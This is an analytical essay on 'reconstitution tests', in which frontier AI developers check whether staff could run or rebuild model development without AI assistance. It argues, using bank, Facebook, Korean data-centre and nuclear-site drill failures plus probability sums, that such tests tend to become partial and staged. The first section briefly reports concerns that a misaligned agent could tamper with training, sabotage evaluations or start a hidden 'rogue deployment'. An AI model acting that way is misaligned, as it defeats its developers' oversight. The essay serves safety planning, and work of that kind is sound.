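# Reconstitution tests at AI developers and the pressures that would make them staged and partial

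## What a reconstitution test at an AI developer would involve

A reconstitution test is an exercise in which an AI company's staff try to run or rebuild all or part of their AI development without help from AI. The idea applies mainly to frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results. OpenAI reports AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A reconstitution test would show how much of the work people could still do without that help.

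No account of a reconstitution test at a frontier AI developer has come to light, so much of what can be said about the subject is forecast. The forecast considered here is that companies that adopt these tests will, over successive rounds, let them become more rehearsed and leave out the hardest parts of the work. Judging that forecast requires some knowledge of what the work involves.

### How developers make a frontier model

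Work on a model begins with gathering text, code, images and other material. Staff remove duplicates and junk, filter out what they do not want the model to learn, and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. Where good examples are scarce, they use existing models to generate more, which is called synthetic data.

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the training code has to split the model and its data across thousands of processors and keep them synchronized. Another group of engineers replaces failed machines and finds slow network links. Meanwhile, researchers run small experiments to settle the training recipe, which is the data, settings and sequence of steps that turn computing power into a finished model. Testing every idea at full size would be too expensive, so they use small models and bet that the results will hold on a large one.

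The company then starts the large training run, called pre-training. The code feeds the model the prepared data in pieces, and at each step the model predicts the next fragment of text. The code computes the model's error, called the loss, and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, averaged over many fragments. The run lasts weeks or months. Chips fail, the loss sometimes jumps for no evident reason, and staff must decide whether to wait, restart from a saved copy or change a setting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe monitoring large runs as particularly tricky because it depends on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

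Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Staff train it on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The practice tasks are called environments, and the score is called the reward signal. Capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A test that skipped this stage would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model good.

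Developers evaluate the model throughout this process, and more intensively before release. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, while others test for dangerous abilities or signs that it deceives its users. Deployment, the final stage, means running the finished model on servers for customers and the company's own staff, keeping the service stable and watching for misuse. Developers spread their safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

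The organisers of a test need smaller units than these stages so that they can withdraw AI from one job at a time or ask staff to rebuild one thing. Twelve components cover the same work.

| Stage | Component | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 1. Data collection and filtering | Gather raw material, remove duplicates and unwanted content, set the mix |
| | 2. Synthetic data | Produce training examples where natural ones are scarce |
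| Training code and hardware | 3. Recipe research | Propose changes to the recipe and try them in small experiments |
| | 4. Training code | Write and debug the software that trains one model across many chips |
| | 5. Cluster operation | Keep chips, network and storage working, and recover from failures |
| Large training run | 6. Large-scale training | Launch the run, watch it, and decide when to intervene |
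| Post-training | 7. Instruction and preference training | Prepare example answers and comparisons, and train on them |
| | 8. Practice environments | Build the tasks on which the model practises |
| | 9. Graders and reward signals | Decide how to score each attempt, and build the scorer |
| Evaluation | 10. Capability evaluation | Measure what the model can do |
| | 11. Safety evaluation | Look for dangerous abilities, deception and sabotage |
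| Deployment | 12. Serving and monitoring | Run the model for users, repair faults, detect misuse |

Any such division is partly arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list everything that AI researchers do, and has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI decided against sorting them by training stage because jobs such as writing code for experiments recur in several stages and some tasks fit none. The twelve components here are sorted by stage and have the same problem. Nearly all of them require programming, so staff who could no longer program without AI would fail at almost every component. Sorting by stage is still useful for a test because most components produce something an organiser can inspect, such as a filtered dataset or a working grader. The twelve components leave out raising money, hiring and buying hardware, although *When AI Builds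 AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that development also depends on these.

Some of the twelve will be hard components, meaning those that staff are least likely to be able to run or rebuild without AI. These will vary from company to company, and a major purpose of testing is to identify them.

### Keeping development running, and rebuilding it

A reconstitution test checks whether staff could keep development running if the company withdrew its AI assistants tomorrow, and whether they could rebuild a component they had lost or no longer trusted.

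Staff can keep development running without AI agents by using the existing code, logs and dashboards and doing the agents' work by hand, more slowly. Rebuilding a component is harder because they need to know why it works as it does, and if an AI agent wrote it, perhaps nobody on the staff ever knew. For example, a team might keep an existing post-training grader going for months without AI. But if the team came to suspect that the agent which wrote it had planted a bias, they would have to write a new grader from a description of its purpose, then work out which models had trained on the old scores. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws which pass from research work into a trained model are expensive to repair, because the company has to retrain, and that they may escape detection altogether. Distrust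 of one component can therefore force staff to rebuild several others.

The most serious reason for wanting answers is that an assistant may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that a misaligned agent working on AI research could tamper with training so that its successor shares its goals, and could sabotage the evaluations that would expose the problem. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, has studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. A company that discovered one would want to switch its agents off, and its staff would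 then have to investigate without their usual tools. The same would happen if an outside attacker had compromised the model.

Outages are probably a more frequent reason. If staff at a frontier developer rely on models that the company itself serves, a serving failure takes the assistants away from the engineers who have to repair it. A government could also order a shutdown. Pistillo and colleagues cite two proposed US laws, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Homeland Security respectively. If such an order covered the model that a company's researchers use every day, they might have very little time to prepare.

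A company cannot tell from its everyday output whether its teams could work without AI assistants. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output can hide the loss of human skill until something breaks. The paper is conceptual and offers no new measurements, but its reasoning readily applies to AI companies. While the assistants work, a team that could manage without them may produce much the same code as a team that could not.

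Every test also needs a No-AI rule, which states the uses of AI that the organisers forbid during the test. A ban on chat assistants and coding agents is simple to write, but Toner and colleagues report that developers also use language models as judges, at massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. If the rule permits those judges, the test leaves part of the dependence on AI unexamined. If it forbids them, staff have to filter and grade some other way, which may mean a different recipe.

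### From a discussion to a full test

The easiest format to run is a discussion, or tabletop exercise. Managers meet, are given a scenario in which the security team has just cut off every AI agent, and say who would do what. In an afternoon they may learn that nobody is responsible for the data filter, or that the instructions for restarting a training run exist only in an agent's notes, but they won't find out whether anyone can do the work.

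A reconstitution test requires staff to do some of the rebuilding. In a drill on a single component, three engineers might get a week and a written specification to rebuild the data filter without AI. The organisers would then run the old and new filters on the same sample and compare what each lets through. In a scaled-down run, staff train a much smaller model by the same recipe instead of repeating the full run. This tests many components together, so it also exposes faults between them, such as a dataset in a format that the training code cannot read. It is a weak check on cluster operation and large-scale training, where much of the difficulty comes from size. A small cluster has fewer machines that can fail, and staff can restart a small run when it goes wrong.

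A full test, the most complete kind of test, covers every component at working scale with ordinary staff. Perhaps no company will ever run one. A test that leaves out some components or runs them at reduced scale is a partial test.

A reconstitution test is partial if it covers only some of a developer's work, and staged if its organisers fix the timing, team, tasks or script in advance so that it is likely to pass. A test can have either property without the other. If an outside auditor arrives unannounced, draws five names from the staff list and asks those five people to rebuild one grader, the test is partial but hardly staged. A complete training run without AI is close to a full test, but it is thoroughly staged if the company has spent six months coaching its engineers through each step. Neither property is a fault in itself, and some notice is sensible, since few managers would pull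 engineers off a live training run without warning. The danger is false assurance, meaning confidence in a capability that the test did not examine.

### What exists so far

Searches of the web and preprint archives up to December 2026 found no reconstitution test by a frontier developer. A company could have run one privately, or mentioned one in a few lines of a long risk report, so this is far from proof that none exists. Work on related subjects reports similar gaps. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits in which staff explain their work without AI help, know of no published regime that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before development can continue. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a test of how well human reviewers catch what AI monitors miss.

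Developers mostly publish information about the AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three quantities: the share of research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. None of them measures what staff could do without AI. Surveys of staff are a poor substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it pointed to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. In the autumn, METR studied in much more depth whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists what METR's team used over its 11 weeks: performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power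 and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The list does not include an exercise with the AI switched off.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower kind of drill, which checks whether people can recognise mistakes in an AI system's advice. The AI stays on throughout, so a person could pass and still be unable to do the job without it.

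The nearest exercise to a reconstitution test ran in the opposite direction, with staff pretending to have AI agents far stronger than any then available. In this two-hour tabletop game, held by METR and set in February 2026, a manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities. Thomas Kwa, who ran the game, gave the imaginary agents a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning they would succeed half the time on well-specified tasks that would take a person 200 hours. On 40-hour tasks they would succeed four times in five. The best real systems then had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Each turn represented half a day and took fifteen minutes, five for a team meeting and ten for the simulated work. Players typed their own and their agents' actions into a shared spreadsheet, and Kwa ruled on how well the agents had done where success was hard to verify. The group got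 through four turns.

Most players guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with real tools. Kwa warned that optimism might have skewed these guesses and was more interested in what slowed players down, which was mostly waiting for experiments, data from human participants, and comments from colleagues. On the second simulated day, one player found that he was fully occupied just understanding what the other players' agents had built.

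Any developer could turn METR's game into an inexpensive reconstitution exercise by asking players to imagine having no AI. The exercise would share the game's weakness, which is that nobody did the work; the players and Kwa only estimated how it would go. Staff who had not written code by hand for months would have little recent experience on which to base estimates of their unaided speed. Kwa hoped to run the game monthly and to try a version about AI research and development, but that version would also have players imagine more AI rather than none.

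### What would count as drift

Drift is the gradual change of a test from full and unrehearsed to partial and staged. No series of tests exists yet, so drift can't be observed. Checking the forecast that tests will drift would require several rounds at one company, with a record of how much notice staff had each time, who picked the team, which of the twelve components the test covered, at what scale, and under what No-AI rule. The forecast gains support if notice gets longer, the same few engineers keep taking part, and hard components are dropped while the pass rate rises. Steady or wider coverage would count against it, especially if the company also runs unannounced rounds and reports failures.

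Two patterns would be easy to mistake for drift. A company that starts with a tabletop exercise and adds a component every year has a partial test for a long time, but the test is becoming more complete, and a careful organisation might well begin this way. A company whose test is narrow and scripted from the first round, and stays so, has not drifted either, although outsiders would have as little reason to trust the result as if it had. If no developer adopts such tests, the forecast goes untested.

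Outsiders may also have trouble seeing any of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. A company could give the same reason for withholding how it runs its training without AI. If it published only that its staff had passed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the staff had completed a full test or only a rehearsed part of one.

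## How partial and staged drills give false assurance

Banks, data centres and nuclear sites have long used drills to test whether they could cope with a breakdown or an attack. Some of these drills left out the part that later broke, and in others the people being tested had seen the questions beforehand. No reconstitution test is on record at an AI developer, so these cases are the closest evidence of how passing a drill can mislead.

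### Drills that missed the part that failed

The best-documented case is TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers at the time. In April 2018 TSB moved its accounts from a computer platform belonging to its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish parent Sabadell, had built the new platform to run in two data centres at once. A load balancer would send each customer to one of the centres, and if either centre failed, the other could serve every customer.

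According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which fined TSB over the move, the bank had planned to test the platform under heavy load with both data centres running. At a meeting on 28 February 2018, someone proposed using only one. TSB decided to keep both so that the test would match conditions on the day of the move. SABIS then made a counter-proposal to test in one centre, and TSB's IT staff accepted.

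TSB's IT staff had a respectable reason for testing only one data centre. TSB had no separate copy of the platform, so the test had to run on machines already serving customers, and including both centres would have put cash machines out of action for three or four hours. The staff also believed that the smaller test was tougher, because if one centre could carry the whole load, two should be able to. That reasoning holds only if the two centres have matching settings, and TSB relied on assurances that they did. Because the staff saw the choice as purely technical, they did not record it or take it to the committee responsible for such decisions.

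The 65-page report on the test results noted that the tests had used "half the installed capacity (one data centre only)" and inferred that live performance should be better. But the heads of TSB's business departments relied on a two-page memo, sent at 17:19 on the evening before the board met, which did not flag this. Neither document listed any risk from testing only one centre. The department heads signed statements that they were ready, and the board received those statements in a 972-page file with a recommendation to proceed.

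TSB made the move on the weekend of 21 and 22 April. Afterwards, the load balancer sometimes sent a customer who had logged in at one centre to the other, where they had no open session, and they saw an error message such as "your session has expired". At times during the first week, customers could not use the app or internet banking at all. A load test in one centre could hardly have exposed this fault, because the load balancer would have had no second centre to send customers to. The regulator said only that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of the configuration errors. Its £18.9 million fine covered failings across the whole programme, including the missing test.

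Facebook's engineers ran more ambitious drills, known as storms, in which they deliberately took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline to see how the remaining systems performed. On 4 October 2021 a bug in a checking tool let through a routine maintenance command that disconnected the company's whole backbone, the network that links its data centres. Facebook (2021) acknowledged the next day that it had never run a storm that simulated the loss of the backbone. It did not explain who had set that limit or why. One plausible reason is that switching off the backbone would have taken Facebook offline everywhere for the length of the drill.

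The engineers also needed the backbone to make the repair, which was not true of anything the storms had covered. When one region goes down, they can use the network and their usual tools to bring it back. This time the outage had disabled many of those tools and the backup route into the data centres. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down. The drills still helped, because the engineers had learnt from them how to bring traffic back gradually, and turning everything on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems.

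A South Korean case shows the effect of a missing backup rather than a missing drill. On 26 September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 public computer systems. Restoring full service took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The fire also destroyed some 858 terabytes of files that about 125,000 officials kept on a shared store called G-Drive. An interior ministry official explained in Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* that G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. The ministry believed that final reports had survived, because officials also stored those in a separate document system.

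A year after the disaster, state auditors found that the National Information Resources Service, which ran the centre, had permanently lost the contents of G-Drive and the National Fire Agency's big-data system, according to 김 (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, a Korean newspaper report on the audit. The service had left both out of its backups because the data was bulky and unstructured. It had backed up a further 237 systems but kept the backups in the same room as the originals, so those systems would have passed a check that backups existed.

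The audit also found a case closer to a partial test. In May 2024 the fire authorities wanted to inspect the building, but the agency refused, saying its computer rooms were a security area. The inspectors therefore never checked room 7-1, which burned out the following year. None of the 96 systems in that room had a standby server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Across the whole centre, 54 of the 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery, and staff used it for only seven of them.

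Other gaps also had reasons that seemed sensible at the time. In March 2024, a government body that used the centre asked for a recovery system for a top-grade service. A month later the agency replied that it could not build one until it had settled its policy, according to an interview in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee. The agency's emergency manual also lacked target times for recovery. Staff started with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

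### Tests that staff saw in advance

Losing the element of surprise can spoil a test, just as omitting a part can. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium, and its guards practise against mock attackers. Their tests covered what they should have, but no longer surprised the guards. In the early 2000s each live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and used live exercises to check only some of them.

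On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four such attacks. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, describes the inquiry that followed. It established that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, and accounts conflicted over who had given permission. The inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable. The site had wanted realistic data for its security plan, and the plan would have rested on these results if the manager had accepted them. He had grounds for doubt only because he could compare the results with a prediction.

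The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They alleged that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, swapped in the best-prepared guards, and kept six or seven extra people armed and on stand-by. Some guards had reportedly put the batteries in their laser hit detectors backwards, or smeared Vaseline on the sensors, so that hits would not register. The inspectors found the testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. They pointed out that training and tests both concentrated on the most vulnerable targets, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. That is a fair point, because it can be hard to tell a staged test from a well-prepared team.

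Wackenhut helped plan the exercises its own guards took part in, and its fee depended on the department's evaluation of its work. The inspectors recommended reconsidering Wackenhut's role in the planning and adding barriers to keep information from reaching the guards.

A different leak occurred at the same site nine years later. After intruders breached Y-12's security in July 2012, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the guards, partly through a written test. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The inspectors had sent the test to the site to have its accuracy checked, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The responsible federal official did not think it was his role to comment on the test, and federal officials at such sites often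 didn't know enough to do so. The company operating Y-12 therefore forwarded it to the guard contractor, whose officers shared it, with the answers, as a training aid. They denied intending to cheat, but the inspector general found this questionable. The inspectors rewrote the test. Oak Ridge Today reported that the contractor, formerly called Wackenhut, later lost the job of guarding Y-12.

The 2012 leak began with a legitimate need to check that the questions were accurate, and the people who knew enough to check them worked for the company being tested. The same problem could arise at an AI company, where the few engineers who understand a post-training grader well enough to set a fair rebuilding task may also be the ones who would take the test.

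### How an exclusion drops out of sight

TSB's load test became misleading in three steps. The IT staff left out the second data centre because testing it would have disrupted customers. The memo the department heads relied on didn't mention this omission. The department heads and the board then took the pass as evidence about the whole platform. Nobody needed to lie, and most of those involved could have defended their decisions given what they knew.

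A reconstitution test could go the same way. Suppose an organiser leaves out large-scale training because the chips are in use for a real model. The team's full report mentions this in one line on page 40. The summary for the board reads "staff completed the exercise without AI assistance", which is true of the exercise. A year later, an executive assures a government that the company could carry on without its models. By then the organiser may have left, and a new team could inherit the exercise without learning that anyone had meant to include large-scale training.

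Only TSB's case documents the whole sequence from a sensible exclusion to a mistaken decision, though the other cases support parts of it. Facebook's engineers had left the backbone out of their drills, but nothing suggests that anyone believed the storms had covered it. South Korea's agency had a reason for leaving G-Drive out of its backups, and users may not have known that there was no second copy, since one ministry reportedly kept all of its work there. At Y-12 the guards faced every scenario that the organisers had planned, and only the surprise was missing. A bare score of four wins out of four would have concealed that as well as TSB's memo concealed the missing data centre, but in both Y-12 incidents someone noticed before the site could rely on the result.

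Where a reason for leaving a part out is on record, it was usually the disruption or expense of including it, such as hours without cash machines or the storage needed for bulky data. It had little to do with how likely the part was to fail. A part is often disruptive or expensive to test because it is large, in constant use or relied on by everything else, and its failure would be serious for the same reasons. An organiser who leaves parts out on this basis will therefore tend to leave out ones that matter more than average.

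### What a partial pass is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how large the resulting error can be. Imagine a company whose work divides into twelve components. Without AI, each of nine components would work with probability 0.98, and each of the three hard components with probability 0.6. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- all nine easier components work: 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83
- all three hard components work: 0.6³ ≈ 0.22
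- all twelve work: 0.83 × 0.22 ≈ 0.18

A test of the nine easier components would pass 83% of the time, but all twelve components would work only 18% of the time. A pass raises that chance only to 22%, because the three hard components must still work. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured such probabilities at an AI company.

Components are independent if learning how one turned out gives no information about any other. Real components are unlikely to be independent, and the effect of a shared cause depends on which components it affects. If the three hard components rely on the knowledge of the same two engineers, they may all work or all fail together. The chance that all three work is then 60% instead of 22%, and the chance that all twelve work rises from 18% to 50%. But the test of the other nine still passes 83% of the time and provides no information about those two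 engineers.

The partial test could be more useful if a single cause affects all twelve components. If staff have generally forgotten how to program without help, they will probably struggle with the nine easier components too, and the results will provide some evidence about the other three.

Other dependencies make matters worse because they cause failures in a real emergency but not in the drill. The two engineers might manage each hard component in turn but not all three in the same week. Or the drill might leave some AI service running, perhaps the tool everyone uses to search the code. Suppose there is a 10% chance that losing this service would stop all work. All nine components would still pass the drill 83% of the time, but in a real withdrawal of AI, all nine would work only 75% of the time, and all twelve only 16%.

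Another way to value a test is to ask how far a pass should change an observer's mind. Call a company able if it could run or rebuild everything without AI, and suppose the observer starts with a 50% belief that it is able. The answer depends on how often able and unable companies pass. In the twelve-component example, a company with at least one failing component would still pass the test of the nine about 80% of the time. An able company would always pass in principle, but people make mistakes under test conditions, so 95% is a reasonable allowance. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief after a pass should be

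0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The observer's estimate has moved by four percentage points. Passing a full test that 90% of able companies and only 10% of unable ones pass would move it to 90%. The full test is harder, so more able companies fail it, but a pass is much stronger evidence of ability because so few unable companies pass.

| Test | Able companies that pass | Unable companies that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
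|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Full test | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Full test, heavily rehearsed | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |

The bottom row shows the effect of staging. If months of coaching get most companies that lack the tested ability through a full test, a pass is only slightly stronger evidence of that ability than a pass on the partial test. False assurance is the gap in the table between 54% and 90% for someone who hears of a pass and assumes the test was full and unrehearsed.

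A long record of success on an unchanged partial test can be worth little more than a single pass. Each partial pass multiplies the odds that the company is able by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so thirteen passes would raise an even chance to 90% if each were independent evidence. Passes on the same test with the same omissions are not independent. An unable company that passed the first time because the test skipped its weak components will probably pass the other twelve times for the same reason.

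### Objections to the cases

These cases were recorded because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often partial drills mislead. Regulators and auditors seldom write at length about a drill that skipped a data centre that later worked perfectly. There must be many such drills, since every exercise leaves something out, and hindsight makes the omission that mattered look more obvious than it was beforehand. An estimate would require a count of all partial drills, including those where the untested part held up. The cases can establish only that competent organisations make this mistake, and how they make it. The 2003 exercise at Y-12 is slightly less affected by this selection bias, because it came to light through a suspiciously good result rather than a disaster.

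The cases are also weak evidence of drift, because none of them includes a series of tests that narrowed round after round. TSB's test shrank from two data centres to one, but this happened within weeks and in a single programme. Facebook had run storm drills for a long time, and there is no sign that they became easier. At Y-12 the alleged coaching went back decades, and if the guards' accounts are right, the tests there did not start out honest and then get worse.

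Some drills have become more realistic and less staged. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which operates South Korea's nuclear plants, built a recovery centre after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022. One of its staff told investigators from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) that the company now tests the centre by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. The staff member added that such drills interrupt services, so they depend on the head of the organisation being willing to run them. This account comes from the company itself and does not cover how well the drills have gone.

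South Korea's government has since followed that example. It planned to require public bodies with disaster recovery systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year from April 2026. By October it had also promised that the most important systems would be recoverable within an hour and that the Daejeon centre would close, according to *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026). Facebook promised to look for ways to simulate the loss of its backbone. At Y-12, Wackenhut reported that it had introduced a procedure to stop managers from adding stand-by guards, in which the organisers record where everyone is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions.

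So drills do not inevitably get easier. But each of these improvements followed a shock or a discovered abuse. The Korean nuclear company acted after natural disasters, the government after a fire, and Facebook after an outage. An AI developer that has never lost access to its models would lack that push, although it could learn from another organization's crisis.

The best defence of partial tests is that they find faults well. In the table, failing the partial test lowers an observer's belief that the company is able from 50% to 20%, while passing raises it by only four points. A failure is informative because so few able companies would fail a narrow test. Partial tests are also easy to repeat, and when only one thing has changed it is easier to see what broke. Facebook's engineers learned from its storms how to restart safely, and TSB's load test may well have shown accurately what one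 data centre could bear. If a manager wants to know whether three engineers can rebuild a data filter, having them try is the right test, but the result can mislead when someone uses it to answer a larger question.

### How far the comparison carries to AI developers

Facebook's outage is the most useful parallel. Each storm drill removed one region while the backbone and the other regions kept working. An AI developer could test its components the same way, withdrawing AI from data filtering in one quarter and from the graders in the next. After twelve such drills, all twelve components would have passed, but in each drill the other eleven would still have had AI, as would any colleagues who helped. Nobody would have tried working with all of it switched off, as they would have to in a serious incident. AI also resembles the backbone because staff may need it for the repair itself, if they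 use it to search the code or interpret error logs.

TSB's engineers could at least argue that their smaller test was the more demanding one, since it put the full load on half the machines. A scaled-down training run puts a small load on a few machines, which is easier in almost every respect. Concluding from its success that a developer can train a frontier model is therefore even less justified than the conclusion that proved wrong at TSB.

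The comparison is weaker in other respects. Facebook and TSB were testing machines, whose settings stay the same between a drill and an emergency unless someone changes them. A reconstitution test tests people, whose skills fade and who change jobs, so even a full and honest one would go out of date faster than a test of a data centre. Two engineers with the same title may also differ greatly in what they can do unaided. The mock attacks at Y-12 are a better match because they also tested people, and their results depended heavily on who took part and what they knew beforehand.

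Whether something "works" is also less clear-cut in AI development than at a bank. TSB's customers needed to log in that morning. A developer that lost its AI assistants might take three weeks over a job that used to take two days, and whether this counts as failure depends on how long the developer can wait. The probability of 0.6 in the example therefore depends on an unstated deadline. With a generous deadline, the hard components might reach 0.9 each, and all twelve would then work about 61% of the time instead of 18%. A company could raise its pass rate by relaxing the deadline a little in every round, without leaving out any components.

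Mistakes also come to light at different speeds. TSB's customers discovered the faulty load balancer within days of the move. A developer with false confidence in its staff would find out only when it had to switch off its AI, which might not happen for years. Until then, each drill the staff passed would seem to confirm that confidence, and the engineers who could have rebuilt the hard components might leave without anyone seeing a reason to replace their knowledge.

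## Compute cost and the exclusion of full-scale training

Of the twelve components, large-scale training is the one a company is most likely to leave out of a reconstitution test. Organisers can check most of the others by sampling. Staff rebuild one filter or one grader, and the result gives some idea of how they would manage the rest. A training run is hard to sample because much of the difficulty comes from its size. A company that wants to see its staff do one without AI must either pay for most of a run or accept an easier substitute.

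### What a frontier run costs

Developers seldom disclose what a run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the duration at 90 to 165 days and the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

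The estimate ranges from $130 million with all three inputs at the low end to $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

If the amount of computation is known, there is another way to price a run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, which Denain and Wu assume to be 15 to 35% in pre-training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the figure to Anthropic's chief science officer. At 23% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would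 take about 122 million chip-hours and cost about $260 million. These estimates are for chips of the H100's generation. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so the cost in 2026 is probably lower.

These are large sums, but final runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending in stock-market filings. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

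No comparable split exists for 2026, though total spending has risen steeply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Both figures include the cost of serving customers.

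If organisers give staff the finished recipe, the test costs about as much as the final training run. If staff have to work out the recipe again, they must also repeat some of the original experiments, which together cost several times more than the final run. A "full retraining" would therefore almost certainly start from a known recipe. Organisers could test recipe research separately by having staff repeat a sample of the experiments, such as five small ones out of five hundred. They couldn't sample a training run in the same way, because completing 1% of it is a different and easier task than completing all of it.

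### What else the chips could do

For a company short of chips, a test costs more than the chips' rental price. The full cost is the opportunity cost, which is the value of the chips' best alternative use. That use is usually running an experiment for the next model or serving customers who are willing to pay.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

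(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

This allows a rough estimate of how much research OpenAI would have lost by repeating the GPT-4.5 run as a test. A research budget of $5 billion a year comes to about $1.7 billion over 122 days, so a $390 million run would have taken 23% of it. With 77% of the compute left and the same staff, progress would have slowed to 0.77^0.45 ≈ 0.89 of its normal rate, a loss of about two weeks of research over the four months. The exponents are modelling assumptions, and the estimate ignores the staff whom the test would take away from other work. The loss would be much greater if the test occupied the only cluster large enough to train the next model, because that training would have to wait until the test was over.

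Renting extra chips avoids the conflict but is expensive. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost far more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A company already paying a premium for capacity would probably pay the same premium for the compute used in a test.

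Developers also limit the compute they use to train models they intend to sell. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and thinks OpenAI decided against a larger run because it would have needed more time and compute when the company was under pressure from competitors. A company that accepts a smaller run for its main product is unlikely to volunteer for a full-scale run just to get a test result.

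### Charging a retraining to the safety budget

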